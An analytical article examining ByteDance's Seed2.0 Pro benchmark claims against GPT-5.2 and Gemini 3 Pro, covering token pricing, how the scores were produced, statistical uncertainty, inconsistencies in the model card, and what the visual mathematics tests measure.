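# Seed2.0 Pro against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro: the benchmark results and what they show

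## What ByteDance released and which models it compared

Seed2.0 is a family of large language models that ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, released on 14 February 2026. It has three general-purpose models, Pro, Lite and Mini, in descending order of size, and a separate Code model for programming. In China, ByteDance sells the models under the name of its chatbot, Doubao, so Seed2.0 Pro is called Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro there. ByteDance also published a model card, a developer's report on a model, with long tables of test scores. On many of these tests, Seed2.0 Pro equals or beats OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Whether the tables support ByteDance's claims depends on how it got the scores and what each test measures.

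According to ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), the announcement by the company's AI research team, Pro and Code were available at launch in the Doubao app and in TRAE, ByteDance's programming tool. Developers could use the whole series through Volcano Engine, the company's cloud platform. 心月 (2026) reports in *字节跳动发布豆包大模型2.0,主打真实世界复杂任务执行力*, a Chinese news article from launch day, that Doubao users got Pro by choosing an "Expert" mode on phone, desktop or web. Reuters, citing QuestMobile's figures, reported that Doubao was China's most widely used AI app at the time.

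### What ByteDance claimed

ByteDance's main claim was that Seed2.0 Pro matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in deep thinking and long, multi-step tasks. On images, it said the model "achieves top scores on most major benchmarks". It also said the price was about an order of magnitude lower than that of comparable models, and that the model ranked sixth for text and third for vision on Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers.

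The emphasis on images has a commercial reason. When ByteDance looked at how business customers in mainland China used its earlier models, the largest share of requests came from people extracting information from messy sources such as charts and scanned documents. (The figures cover only customers who had agreed to share their data.)

In the main image table of ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), Seed2.0 Pro has the best score, alone or tied, in 31 of 52 rows, or about 60 percent. The claim that it leads on most image benchmarks is therefore numerically correct, though ByteDance largely measured the scores itself. Its serious competitor on images is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which leads alone in 13 rows, compared with three for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Lite leads in the remaining three.

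ByteDance qualified its claim of parity more heavily in the model card than in the launch post. In the model card, it wrote that Seed2.0 performs on par with the leading international models on standard benchmarks, but also that the series "still have gaps with international frontier LLMs" ("frontier" means the most capable models). Among these gaps, it listed Claude's considerable lead in coding and Gemini's lead in long-tail knowledge, meaning obscure facts that few documents mention. Near the end of the launch post, ByteDance described the gaps more mildly, as room for improvement on some difficult benchmarks.

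### The models in the tables

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes three versions, Instant, Thinking and Pro; developers who request plain "gpt-5.2" get Thinking. The model accepts text and images but not audio or video, according to OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5.2*.

Gemini 3 Pro is a few weeks older, released on 18 November 2025 according to *Gemini 3 Pro* on LLM Stats, a site that collects model specifications. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists a wider range of inputs for it: text, code, images, audio, video and PDF files. Both models answer only in text.

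The difference in inputs means that any claim of parity with GPT-5.2 on visual tasks can cover only still images. Seed2.0 Pro takes video, and ByteDance tested it on video at length, but the only outside models in the video table are Google's.

Claude Opus 4.5 is the third model from outside ByteDance in the image table. It also appears in the tables for language and for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), together with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model. ByteDance compared Lite and Mini with smaller rivals, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in separate language tables. The image and video tables also include Seed1.8, the December 2025 ByteDance model that Seed2.0 replaced, so readers can separate what is new in Seed2.0 from what ByteDance could already do.

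### How to read a score

The models in the image table are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Typically, one component converts the image into a series of numerical codes, and the language model processes these together with the codes for the text. For example, a student can photograph a geometry problem and get a written solution.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the simplest kind, the score is the percentage of the model's answers that match the stored correct ones. Seed2.0 Pro's 88.8 on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, means it answered about 89% of them correctly. On DynaMath, another set of visual mathematics problems, a model earns credit for a problem only if it solves all ten variants of it, which helps explain why no model in the table scores above 70.5. On two of the image tests, the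 score measures error, so lower is better. The same score can mean very different things on different tests, so the useful comparison is between models on the same row.

"High" in many of the column headings refers to reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. At higher settings the model writes more intermediate steps, which usually improves the answer but costs more. GPT-5.2 has five settings: none, low, medium, high and xhigh. OpenAI ran most of its own published tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking at xhigh, one step above high.

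For images, ByteDance reported Pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves when it gets one attempt at each. The more generous measure is Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose that a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a particular problem on any attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts is

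1 − (1 − 0.3)^8 ≈ 0.94.

ByteDance used Pass@8 for one of its tests, on formal mathematical proofs. Pass@8 counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, so a model with a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 94 percent chance of passing. The increase over a whole benchmark is usually smaller, because the model will never solve some problems however often it tries, but Pass@8 scores still aren't comparable with Pass@1 scores.

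### Is it really ten times cheaper?

Developers pay for these models by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. There is one price for the tokens that they send in and a higher one for the tokens that the model writes. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. ByteDance's own price list does not show that factor for either of the two models that it claimed to match:

| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Input price relative to Seed2.0 Pro | Output price relative to Seed2.0 Pro |
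|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 0.47 | 2.37 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 14.00 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.00–4.00 | 12.00–18.00 | 4.3–8.5 | 5.1–7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 10.6 | 10.5 |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 costs ten times as much. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* uses that model for the comparison in its text, though its table includes the others. GDN Online reported the saving in the same sentence as parity with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and few readers would have guessed from it that the factor was four or five. ByteDance's wording is still defensible, because "roughly an order of magnitude" is loose and, on a logarithmic scale, anything above about 3.2 is closer to ten than to one.

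The table also flatters Seed2.0 Pro on long prompts. ByteDance charges more per token as the input grows, and the $0.47 and $2.37 are what it calls a single representative price. In yuan (¥3.41 and ¥17.04) they sit about 7 percent above the cheapest band, which 心月 gives as ¥3.2 and ¥16 for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. 302.AI's *doubao-seed-2.0-pro* (2026), a reseller's page, lists what it describes as the official prices for the higher bands. Google raises its price too, but only for prompts above 200,000 tokens, according to Codnaut's *2025-11-18 Daily AI Updates* (2025). Matching the bands gives a different picture (each cell has the input price first, then the output price):

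| Prompt length, tokens | Seed2.0 Pro, $ per million tokens | Gemini 3 Pro relative to Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 relative to Seed2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,000 | 0.46 / 2.28 | 4.3 / 5.3 | 3.8 / 6.1 |
| 32,000–128,000 | 0.69 / 3.50 | 2.9 / 3.4 | 2.5 / 4.0 |
| 128,000–200,000 | 1.37 / 6.85 | 1.5 / 1.8 | 1.3 / 2.0 |
| 200,000–256,000 | 1.37 / 6.85 | 2.9 / 2.6 | 1.3 / 2.0 |

The top of the Gemini range in the first table, 8.5 times for input and 7.6 for output, compares Google's price for very long prompts with ByteDance's price for fairly short ones, so no customer faces that gap. If the reseller's figures are right, Seed2.0 Pro is cheaper at every length, but GPT-5.2 costs at most twice as much for a prompt as long as a book. This is awkward for ByteDance, which wrote in its launch post that companies want a model for "heavy reading".

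Token prices alone also don't show which model is cheaper for a given job, because models can use different numbers of tokens to reach an equally good answer. At the representative prices, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs 1.7 cents with Seed2.0 Pro and 8.8 cents with GPT-5.2, about five times as much. If Seed2.0 Pro needed twice as many output tokens for an equally good answer, its cost would rise to 2.8 cents, and GPT-5.2 would cost about three times as much. Seed2.0 Pro could just as well need fewer tokens, which would widen the gap. OpenAI said that although GPT-5.2 costs more per token than its predecessor, it reached a given level of quality for less money on several agent tests because it used fewer tokens.

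### What has replaced these models

The comparison dates from February 2026, and all the companies in it have since updated their models. ByteDance upgraded Seed2.0 Lite at the end of April and added audio input. According to ByteDance Seed's project page, *Seed2.0*, the new Lite scores higher than February's Pro on several image tests. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual perception, Lite scored 64.7 and Pro 60.6.

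The same page also has scores for two newer rivals, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Seed2.0 Pro quickly lost some of its February leads to them. Its MathVision score of 88.8 was the highest at launch, but GPT-5.4 scored 90.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.0. On BabyVision, the two newer models scored well below Seed2.0 Pro, at 53.4 and 54.4 respectively.

Seed2.1 followed on 23 June 2026, in Pro and Turbo versions. *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* (心月, 2026) lists Seed2.1 Pro at ¥6 per million input tokens and ¥30 per million output tokens. That is nearly double the lowest price of Seed2.0 Pro, so the newer model has a smaller price advantage. Turbo costs half as much as the new Pro. ByteDance also introduced Doubao-Seed-Evolving, a version for coding and agent work that it planned to update two to four times a month.

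OpenAI now describes GPT-5.2 as a "previous frontier model", and by July 2026 it was directing developers to GPT-5.6. Roboflow's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page on a site for trying out vision models, lists that model as deprecated from 9 March 2026, a little over three weeks after ByteDance published its tables, and suggests Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. Visitors can still look up Gemini 3 Pro's results on the site, but they can no longer run the model there to check ByteDance's numbers.

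## How ByteDance produced and reported the scores

ByteDance ran most of the tests itself, on its competitors' models as well as its own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) instead defaults to the scores that other companies published for their own models. Those scores come from tests that each company set up to suit its own model. A company that runs every model itself can use the same questions and scoring throughout, but it has more practice getting good answers from its own model than from the others.

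Technical problems can also disrupt tests of a competitor's model. Google DeepMind left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its mathematics and chemistry olympiad results because the model returned empty responses. It left GPT-5.2 out of a programming test because requests to OpenAI kept timing out. If a tester counts these failures as wrong answers, the competitor's score drops for reasons unrelated to ability.

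### Copied scores and measured scores

In the image table, ByteDance Seed put a star next to each score that it copied from a published report. Of the 100 combined scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, only 12 have stars (nine for Gemini 3 Pro and three for GPT-5.2). ByteDance presumably measured the other 88 itself, along with all 46 of Claude Opus 4.5's scores.

Two of GPT-5.2's starred scores, 79.5 on MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images) and 82.1 on the reasoning half of CharXiv (charts from scientific papers), come from OpenAI's launch post. Gemini 3 Pro's starred 81.0 on MMMU-Pro matches the figure in Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. GPT-5.2's third starred score, on the document test OmniDocBench, isn't in OpenAI's post, and the note under the table refers only to "the technical report".

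The language table has no stars, but ByteDance seems to have copied some of its scores too. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the table lists 92.4 for GPT-5.2 and 91.9 for Gemini 3 Pro, the same scores OpenAI and Google published. Gemini 3 Pro's 72.1 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, also matches Google's figure.

For agent tests, ByteDance used a more generous rule, giving each competitor the higher of the score in the official documentation and the score from ByteDance's own tests. This slightly favors the competitors even if both measurements are fair, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points, the higher one would average about 1.1 points above the true value.

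ByteDance misapplied this rule on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, and so ranked Seed2.0 Pro second instead of first. The table has 77.9 for "GPT-5.2 High" and 77.3 for Seed2.0 Pro, but OpenAI reported 77.9 for GPT-5.2 Pro, a much more expensive version. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the model ByteDance was comparing, scored 65.8. With that score in the table, Seed2.0 Pro would have led by more than nine points, with Claude Opus 4.5 second. In the launch post, ByteDance Seed mentioned high scores on seven search and research tests, which is the number on which Seed2.0 Pro came first, but the correct GPT-5.2 score would have made it eight.

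ByteDance may have departed from its rule in the opposite direction on SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs. OpenAI reported 74.6 for GPT-5.2, but ByteDance's table has 48.9. The two companies may have tested different questions, because OpenAI used a subset called IC Diamond and omitted 40 of the subset's 237 problems that didn't run on its systems. If ByteDance used the same subset, it should have reported 74.6 under its own rule.

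A few cells have a second number in parentheses, which ByteDance describes as the result under "aligned settings", apparently meaning the same setup for every model. The two numbers can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 76.1 on DeepSearchQA, another web research test, but 41.6 under aligned settings. In agent tests, the tools and instructions given to a model can evidently affect the score more than the choice of model does.

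ByteDance also changed some of the agent tests. It repaired broken test environments and dropped tasks that gave unstable results or whose reference solutions failed the tasks' own checks. It removed three tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, because of network restrictions and security concerns. These changes are sensible, since a task whose official solution fails can't measure much. But scores on a modified test aren't strictly comparable with scores on the original, and the higher-of-two rule can put both kinds of score in the same row.

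ByteDance made smaller choices of this sort for images. On MTVQA, a multilingual test about text in pictures, it used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the answers instead of matching them against the stored answers by fixed rules. The same judge presumably scored every model in the row, so those scores can still be compared with each other, but they may not be comparable with MTVQA scores from elsewhere.

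### "High" is not GPT-5.2's highest setting

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists high as both the default and the top reasoning level for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5.2, high is one level below the top, xhigh, which OpenAI used for its own scores. ByteDance therefore compared Gemini 3 Pro at full effort with GPT-5.2 at slightly less than full effort, except where it copied OpenAI's scores, so the column headed "GPT-5.2 High" mixes two settings.

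This probably made little difference on text. Several tests appear in both companies' tables with different numbers, so ByteDance can't simply have copied them:

| Test | GPT-5.2 at high, according to ByteDance | GPT-5.2 at xhigh, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 90.3 | 89.6 |
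| Graphwalks BFS (long texts) | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| Graphwalks Parents (long texts) | 99.7 | 89.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 89.9 | 86.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 57.5 | 52.9 |

ByteDance's score for GPT-5.2 is higher than OpenAI's in six of the seven rows. Some of that may come from differences in the tests. ByteDance measured text length differently on Graphwalks, and OpenAI's ARC-AGI scores are labeled "Verified" while ByteDance's aren't, so the two companies may have used different puzzles. Still, ByteDance probably wouldn't have published these numbers if it were trying to make GPT-5.2 look bad. It also reported a slightly higher score for Gemini 3 Pro than Google did on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems (24.5 against 23.4).

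This check doesn't work for images, where ByteDance makes its strongest claims. OpenAI's launch post has only two tool-free scores for benchmarks in ByteDance's image table, and ByteDance copied both.

Two other settings could affect the image scores. OpenAI recommends letting GPT-5.2 run Python code on visual tasks, which raised its score on the CharXiv reasoning questions from 82.1 to 88.7. ByteDance used the lower figure. The comparison is fair if Seed2.0 Pro also worked without tools, but a developer who turns Python on will get better results from GPT-5.2 than the table suggests, and Seed2.0 Pro might improve with Python too. Gemini 3 Pro has a setting for how much detail it keeps from each image, and Google's blog post *Gemini 3 Pro: the frontier of vision AI* recommends a high value for dense text and complex documents. ByteDance's description of its image tests doesn't give the value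 it used.

The tables also leave out the strongest versions of both rivals, except for a GPT-5.2 Pro score that appears by accident in the BrowseComp row. GPT-5.2 Pro beat GPT-5.2 Thinking on most of the tests for which OpenAI published both scores, though often by only a point or two. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Pro scored 36.6 without tools and Thinking scored 34.5. Google's counterpart to Pro is Deep Think, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes as an optional mode for complex problems.

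Leaving out GPT-5.2 Pro is reasonable in a comparison of everyday models. GPT-5.2 Pro costs $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens, 12 times as much as GPT-5.2 and roughly 45 to 70 times as much as Seed2.0 Pro. But the omission means ByteDance claimed parity with its competitors' standard models, not the best they sold.

### How large a lead has to be

A test score is partly luck, because the test has a limited number of questions. A different set of questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is

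√(p(1 − p) / n).

For MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, ByteDance used the version with 1,000 questions. Seed2.0 Pro scored 89.8, so the standard error is √(0.898 × 0.102 / 1000) ≈ 0.0096, or about one percentage point. A range of two standard errors on either side, here from about 88 to 92, will contain the model's true score about 95 percent of the time. (The true score is what it would get with an unlimited supply of such questions.)

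The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score. GPT-5.2's 83.1 on MathVista has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Combining the two models' standard errors gives √(1.0² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.5 points for the gap between them. The gap is 6.7 points, more than four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation overstates the uncertainty a bit, because both models answered the same questions and an unusually hard batch would have lowered both scores.

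ZeroBench has 100 main questions, all visual puzzles designed to be almost impossible for current models. Seed2.0 Pro got 12 right, GPT-5.2 and the older Seed1.8 each got 11, and Gemini 3 Pro got 10. The standard error of Seed2.0 Pro's score is 3.2 points, so a lead of one question is practically meaningless. ByteDance nevertheless cited this result as a sign of "robust problem-solving abilities".

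Scores also vary randomly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Google DeepMind deals with this by averaging several runs on small tests, for example eight runs on the theory problems of the 2025 physics olympiad. But averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. ByteDance's tables have no margins of error, while some outside testers print one next to each score. In Vals AI's *Gemini 3 Pro (11/25)*, the margins range from 0.29 to 5.30 points depending on the test.

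They do, however, accidentally show how much the scores vary, because 11 tests appear twice in the model card, once in the tables of basic abilities and again in a table of advanced tasks. (One of them appears under two names, BABE and BIObench, but the competitors' scores are identical.) Seed2.0 Pro's two scores differ on seven of the 11 tests. The biggest difference is on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where it scored 48.5 in one table and 52.1 in the other. GPT-5.2 has 49.7 in both, so it is ahead of Seed2.0 Pro in one table and behind it in the other. The median difference across the seven tests is 1.4 points.

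ByteDance probably ran its own model again and mostly reused the old numbers for the others. Of the 44 repeated scores for competitors, only two changed. GPT-5.2 dropped from 42.0 to 36.6 on the hard part of HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 56.9 to 54.2 on Terminal-Bench. Seed2.0 Pro's score is higher in the advanced table on four of the seven tests and lower on three, so there is no clear sign that ByteDance picked its better runs. If rerunning a model can easily move its score by a point or more, a half-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

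### Counting the wins

Seed2.0 Pro beats both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in 32 of the 52 rows of the image table. It ties with Gemini 3 Pro for the lead in two and loses to at least one of them in 18. The previous section's count of 31 first places differs slightly because it also includes Claude Opus 4.5 and ByteDance's Lite model.

| Category | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 | 1 | 1 |
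| Science and engineering | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Visual puzzles | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Perception and recognition | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| General questions about images | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Pointing and counting | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatial understanding | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Documents and charts | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Long documents | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 2 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 has no score in four rows, three of them in the long-document category. Without those four rows, Seed2.0 Pro has 29 wins, two ties and 17 losses. Seed2.0 Pro won every long-document row, but most of those wins were over Gemini 3 Pro alone.

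On the image tests ByteDance selected, Seed2.0 Pro beats GPT-5.2 in 41 of the 48 rows where both have scores. Against Gemini 3 Pro, it wins 35 rows, ties two and loses 15. The phrase "matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro" therefore understates its lead over GPT-5.2 on these tests.

Many of these wins are small. If a gap of two points or less counts as a draw, except on the two tests that measure error on a different scale, Seed2.0 Pro has 20 wins, 24 draws and eight losses. This threshold is crude, because the right one depends on the number of questions in each test. But the count suggests that nearly half the rows don't separate Seed2.0 Pro from its better rival, and that it still wins considerably more often than it loses in the rest.

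The bigger problem is that ByteDance chose the tests in the table, and the total depends on that choice. With only the science, counting and document categories, Seed2.0 Pro would have six wins and nine losses. With only perception, spatial understanding and long documents, it would have 13 wins and three losses. Some tests also count twice. Seed2.0 Pro wins both ZeroBench rows, one for the main questions and one for the sub-questions, and loses both CharXiv rows.

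ByteDance doesn't seem to have skewed the results through the number of tests it put in each category. Weighting the nine categories equally barely changes the share of wins, which is then about 61 percent. It is harder to check how ByteDance chose tests within those categories and what it left out altogether. For example, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2's ability to understand software interfaces and reported 86.3 (with Python) on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test that uses screenshots. ByteDance's image table has no test of that kind, so the 32 wins are little help to a company that needs a model to operate office software.

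### Where the text and the tables disagree

In several places, ByteDance's descriptions of results in the model card don't match its tables. GPT-5.2 scored 63.3 on HealthBench and Seed2.0 Pro scored 57.7, but ByteDance wrote that Seed2.0 Pro "leads on HealthBench". It also wrote that the model ranks first on Frames, a test of combining facts from several documents, where it is second with 84.5 to Claude Opus 4.5's 84.7.

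ByteDance's description of its results on SWE-Evo, a test of upgrading existing software, is stranger. It reported "distinctive gains" that point to "robust evolutionary code improvement", but Seed2.0 Pro scored 8.5, the lowest of the five large models, and even the smaller Lite scored 10.6. In the introduction to the same document, ByteDance correctly gave SWE-Evo as an example of its considerable gap with Claude.

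ByteDance also contradicted itself about SuperGPQA, a broad test of specialist knowledge. In the introduction, it used the test to illustrate an obvious gap with Gemini, but in the results section it called Seed2.0 Pro "neck-and-neck" with both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Seed2.0 Pro scored 68.7, GPT-5.2 scored 67.9 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.8, so the second description is right only about GPT-5.2.

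The launch post has a similar problem. ByteDance Seed praised the model's results on science tests "such as FrontierSci, with scores in some scenarios exceeding GPT-5.2". Seed2.0 Pro ties with GPT-5.2 on one of the two FrontierSci tests (25.0 each) and trails it by a point on the other. It doesn't beat GPT-5.2 in any of the six STEM rows of the language table. It does lead on AInstein Bench, in the separate table of advanced tasks, by 47.7 to 41.3.

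Nearly all the errors in the prose make Seed2.0 Pro look better than the tables do. One exception is LogicVista, a visual logic test, where the text gives 81.4 and the table 81.9. The errors in the tables are less one-sided, and the BrowseComp mistake worked against ByteDance, so the tables are the better guide where the two conflict.

### Changes between versions

ByteDance appears not to have revised its main results between February and June. The image table in the model card that ByteDance Seed republished on 30 June matches the one on its results page, which predates the April upgrade of Lite. Figures that early readers quoted from the 68-page February version, including the prices and the mathematics olympiad results, are also unchanged in the June text. The launch post is dated 14 February but cites Arena rankings from 16 February, so ByteDance either edited it later or published it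 after the date it carries.

The results page introduces an error by swapping Lite's scores on two of ByteDance's in-house business tests. The model card gives Lite 68.2 for answering questions from reference material and 62.0 for complex workflows, and the results page reverses them. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each have their two scores swapped as well. The error is probably clerical, since the model card lists the two tests in one order for large models and in the opposite order for small ones. Pasting the tables together without checking the labels would produce this swap. Seed2.0 Pro's scores are unaffected.

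The video scores changed more. After the April upgrade, ByteDance Seed posted new numbers for Gemini 3 Pro on five video tests, four of them higher than before. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell only on TOMATO, a test of recognizing motion, from 59.6 to 55.8. That widened Seed2.0 Pro's lead from 0.3 points to 4.1, though its own score didn't change. On VideoSimpleQA, which asks factual questions about videos, a tie at 71.9 became a narrow lead for Gemini 3 Pro. The page no longer lists Gemini 3 Pro's 52.7 on VideoEval-Pro, which had beaten Seed2.0 Pro's 48.0. The page has no explanation for these changes, so small leads in the video table deserve even more caution than those in the image table.

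### A misquoted programming score

Readers have also made mistakes in reporting the scores. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Seed2.0 Pro scored 87.8 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 87.7, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7. A forum post summarizing the model card listed GPT-5.2's score as 62.6, which is the score of the smaller GPT-5 mini. The error made Seed2.0 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 look like 25.2 points instead of 0.1.

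The mistake is easy to make on ByteDance's results page, where the GPT-5 mini column is right next to the GPT-5.2 column. The model card puts the small models in a separate table.

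## Visual mathematics, science and logic puzzles

Seed2.0 Pro's case for leading in visual reasoning is strongest in mathematics. In the launch post, ByteDance Seed said the model achieved state-of-the-art results on MathVista, MathVision, MathKangaroo and MathCanvas. The company's table supports this, although Pro tied with Gemini 3 Pro on MathVista. On DynaMath, another visual maths test, GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's smaller model, Lite, both scored slightly higher than Pro.

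| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Questions | Seed2.0 Pro's gap to the better rival | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 89.8 | 83.1 | 89.8 | 1,000 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| MathVision | 88.8 | 86.8 | 86.1 | 3,040 | +2.0 | 0.8 |
| MathKangaroo | 90.5 | 86.9 | 84.4* | 168 | +3.6 | 3.4 |
| MathCanvas | 61.9 | 55.3 | 58.8 | 3,000 | +3.1 | 1.3 |
| DynaMath | 68.9 | 70.1 | 63.3 | 501 | −1.2 | 2.9 |

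(As before, a star marks a copied score.)

A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck. By that standard, Seed2.0 Pro beats both rivals on MathVision and MathCanvas. The MathVision result assumes that ByteDance used all 3,040 questions; on the 304-question version, a two-point lead could easily be luck. Seed2.0 Pro's lead on MathKangaroo is larger than its lead on MathVision but is much weaker evidence, because 3.6 points on 168 questions is only about six problems. On DynaMath, it effectively ties with GPT-5.2.

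### What the mathematics tests involve

MathVista gives the model a picture, such as a bar chart, a geometry diagram, a graph of a function or a photograph, and a short question about it. The model answers by choosing an option or giving a number. A language model extracts the final answer from the response, and the scorer checks it against the stored one. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) takes most of its 6,141 questions from 28 existing datasets. ByteDance used a 1,000-question subset called testmini.

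The best model Lu and colleagues tested on MathVista in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V, scored 49.9. People with at least a high school diploma, recruited online and given 20 minutes for five questions, scored 60.3. Two models now score 89.8, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the best ones.

It is also a questionable test of mathematics. Many of its questions mostly test recognition, as Wang, Pan and colleagues found in *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with the MATH-Vision Dataset*. For example, 310 of them are about the age gap between two people in a photograph, and another 72 are about how many of the people shown were born in a given period. Answering these requires knowing who the people are.

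GPT-5.2 may have scored poorly on MathVista because it declined to identify people in photographs. It beat Gemini 3 Pro on three of the other four tests but trailed it here by 6.7 points. OpenAI trained some earlier models not to identify real people from their faces. The 382 questions that require this make up about 6 percent of the full MathVista set. If the testmini subset has the same share and GPT-5.2 declined to answer all of them, it would lose about six points, nearly the whole gap. This is a guess, since ByteDance published only the overall score, but it is a reason not to read the gap as a difference in mathematical ability.

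Wang and colleagues built MathVision to fix these problems. They collected 3,040 questions from 19 competitions, ranging from elementary to high school level. About half are multiple choice, and the model has to answer the rest without options. In one question from a test for elementary school students, the model has to work out how many bricks are missing from a hole in a wall. The answer is six, but in 2024 GPT-4o answered eight and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered nine.

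Models have improved quickly at these problems. On the MATH-Vision leaderboard, hosted on the project website for *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4V scored 22.8 percent in February 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.3 percent in March 2025. The human average is 68.8 percent. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro scored 48.6 percent in February 2025. Seed1.8 scored 81.3 percent in ByteDance's own tests, and Seed2.0 Pro scored 88.8 percent, about 40 points more than Doubao-1.5-pro a year earlier.

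MathKangaroo uses problems from Math Kangaroo, an international contest for schoolchildren. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from the MathArena evaluation project, the 2025 set has 168 multiple-choice problems. Each is a single image containing both the text and the drawing, so the model has to read the question from it. ByteDance probably used this set, since it cites the same source for MathKangaroo as for two of MathArena's text-only competitions.

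ByteDance described its MathKangaroo score as the average over "all bimonthly competitions in 2025", which is probably a mistranslation. *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (2024) explains that the contest has six exams a year, one for each pair of school grades. Contestants earn three, four or five points for a problem, depending on its difficulty. ByteDance reported plain accuracy, so an easy problem for six-year-olds counts as much as a hard one.

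The problems in MathCanvas come from textbooks, exams and websites for middle and high school students. Each has one to three sub-questions, according to *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026). In *MathCanvas*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to filter out problems whose images played no part in the reasoning, and excluded multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't guess. Many problems become easier if the solver draws something, such as an extra line across a triangle.

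ByteDance used the stricter of the two MathCanvas scoring rules, which gives a model credit only if it answers every sub-question correctly. This helps explain why the scores are around 60 while those on MathVision are near 90. GPT-4.1 extracts and checks the answers. Shi and colleagues designed the test for models that can draw diagrams as they work. The models in ByteDance's table answer in text, so they had to reason about any added lines without drawing them, or describe them in words.

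### What 68.9 percent on DynaMath means

*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can solve the same problem when the details change. It uses 501 short programs, each of which generates many versions of one question with different numbers, shapes or graphs. A model gets credit for a question only if it solves all ten generated variants.

Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of solving any variant, and that its errors are independent. Its chance of solving all ten is *p*^10, so a score of 68.9 percent would imply

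*p* = 0.689^(1/10) ≈ 0.963.

Seed2.0 Pro would then answer a single variant correctly about 96 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 96.5 percent for GPT-5.2 and 95.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, so a difference of one point per variant would produce the gap of almost seven points between those two in the table.

Errors on DynaMath are far from independent. Zou and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got 64.8 percent of individual variants right and solved all ten variants of 35.3 percent of the questions. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved all ten for only about 1.3 percent (0.648^10).

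The main reason is that some questions are easy for a model in every version and others are hard in every version. The errors also follow patterns within a question. One example shows the V-shaped graph of an absolute value function and asks whether the function is differentiable at *x* = 0. The answer is no if the point of the V is at zero, and yes if the V is shifted to the left or right. GPT-4o tended to answer as if the point were at zero even when it wasn't, and it repeated the mistake when Zou and colleagues ran the same variant again. About 22 percent of the questions had some variants that GPT-4o could solve and others it got wrong every time.

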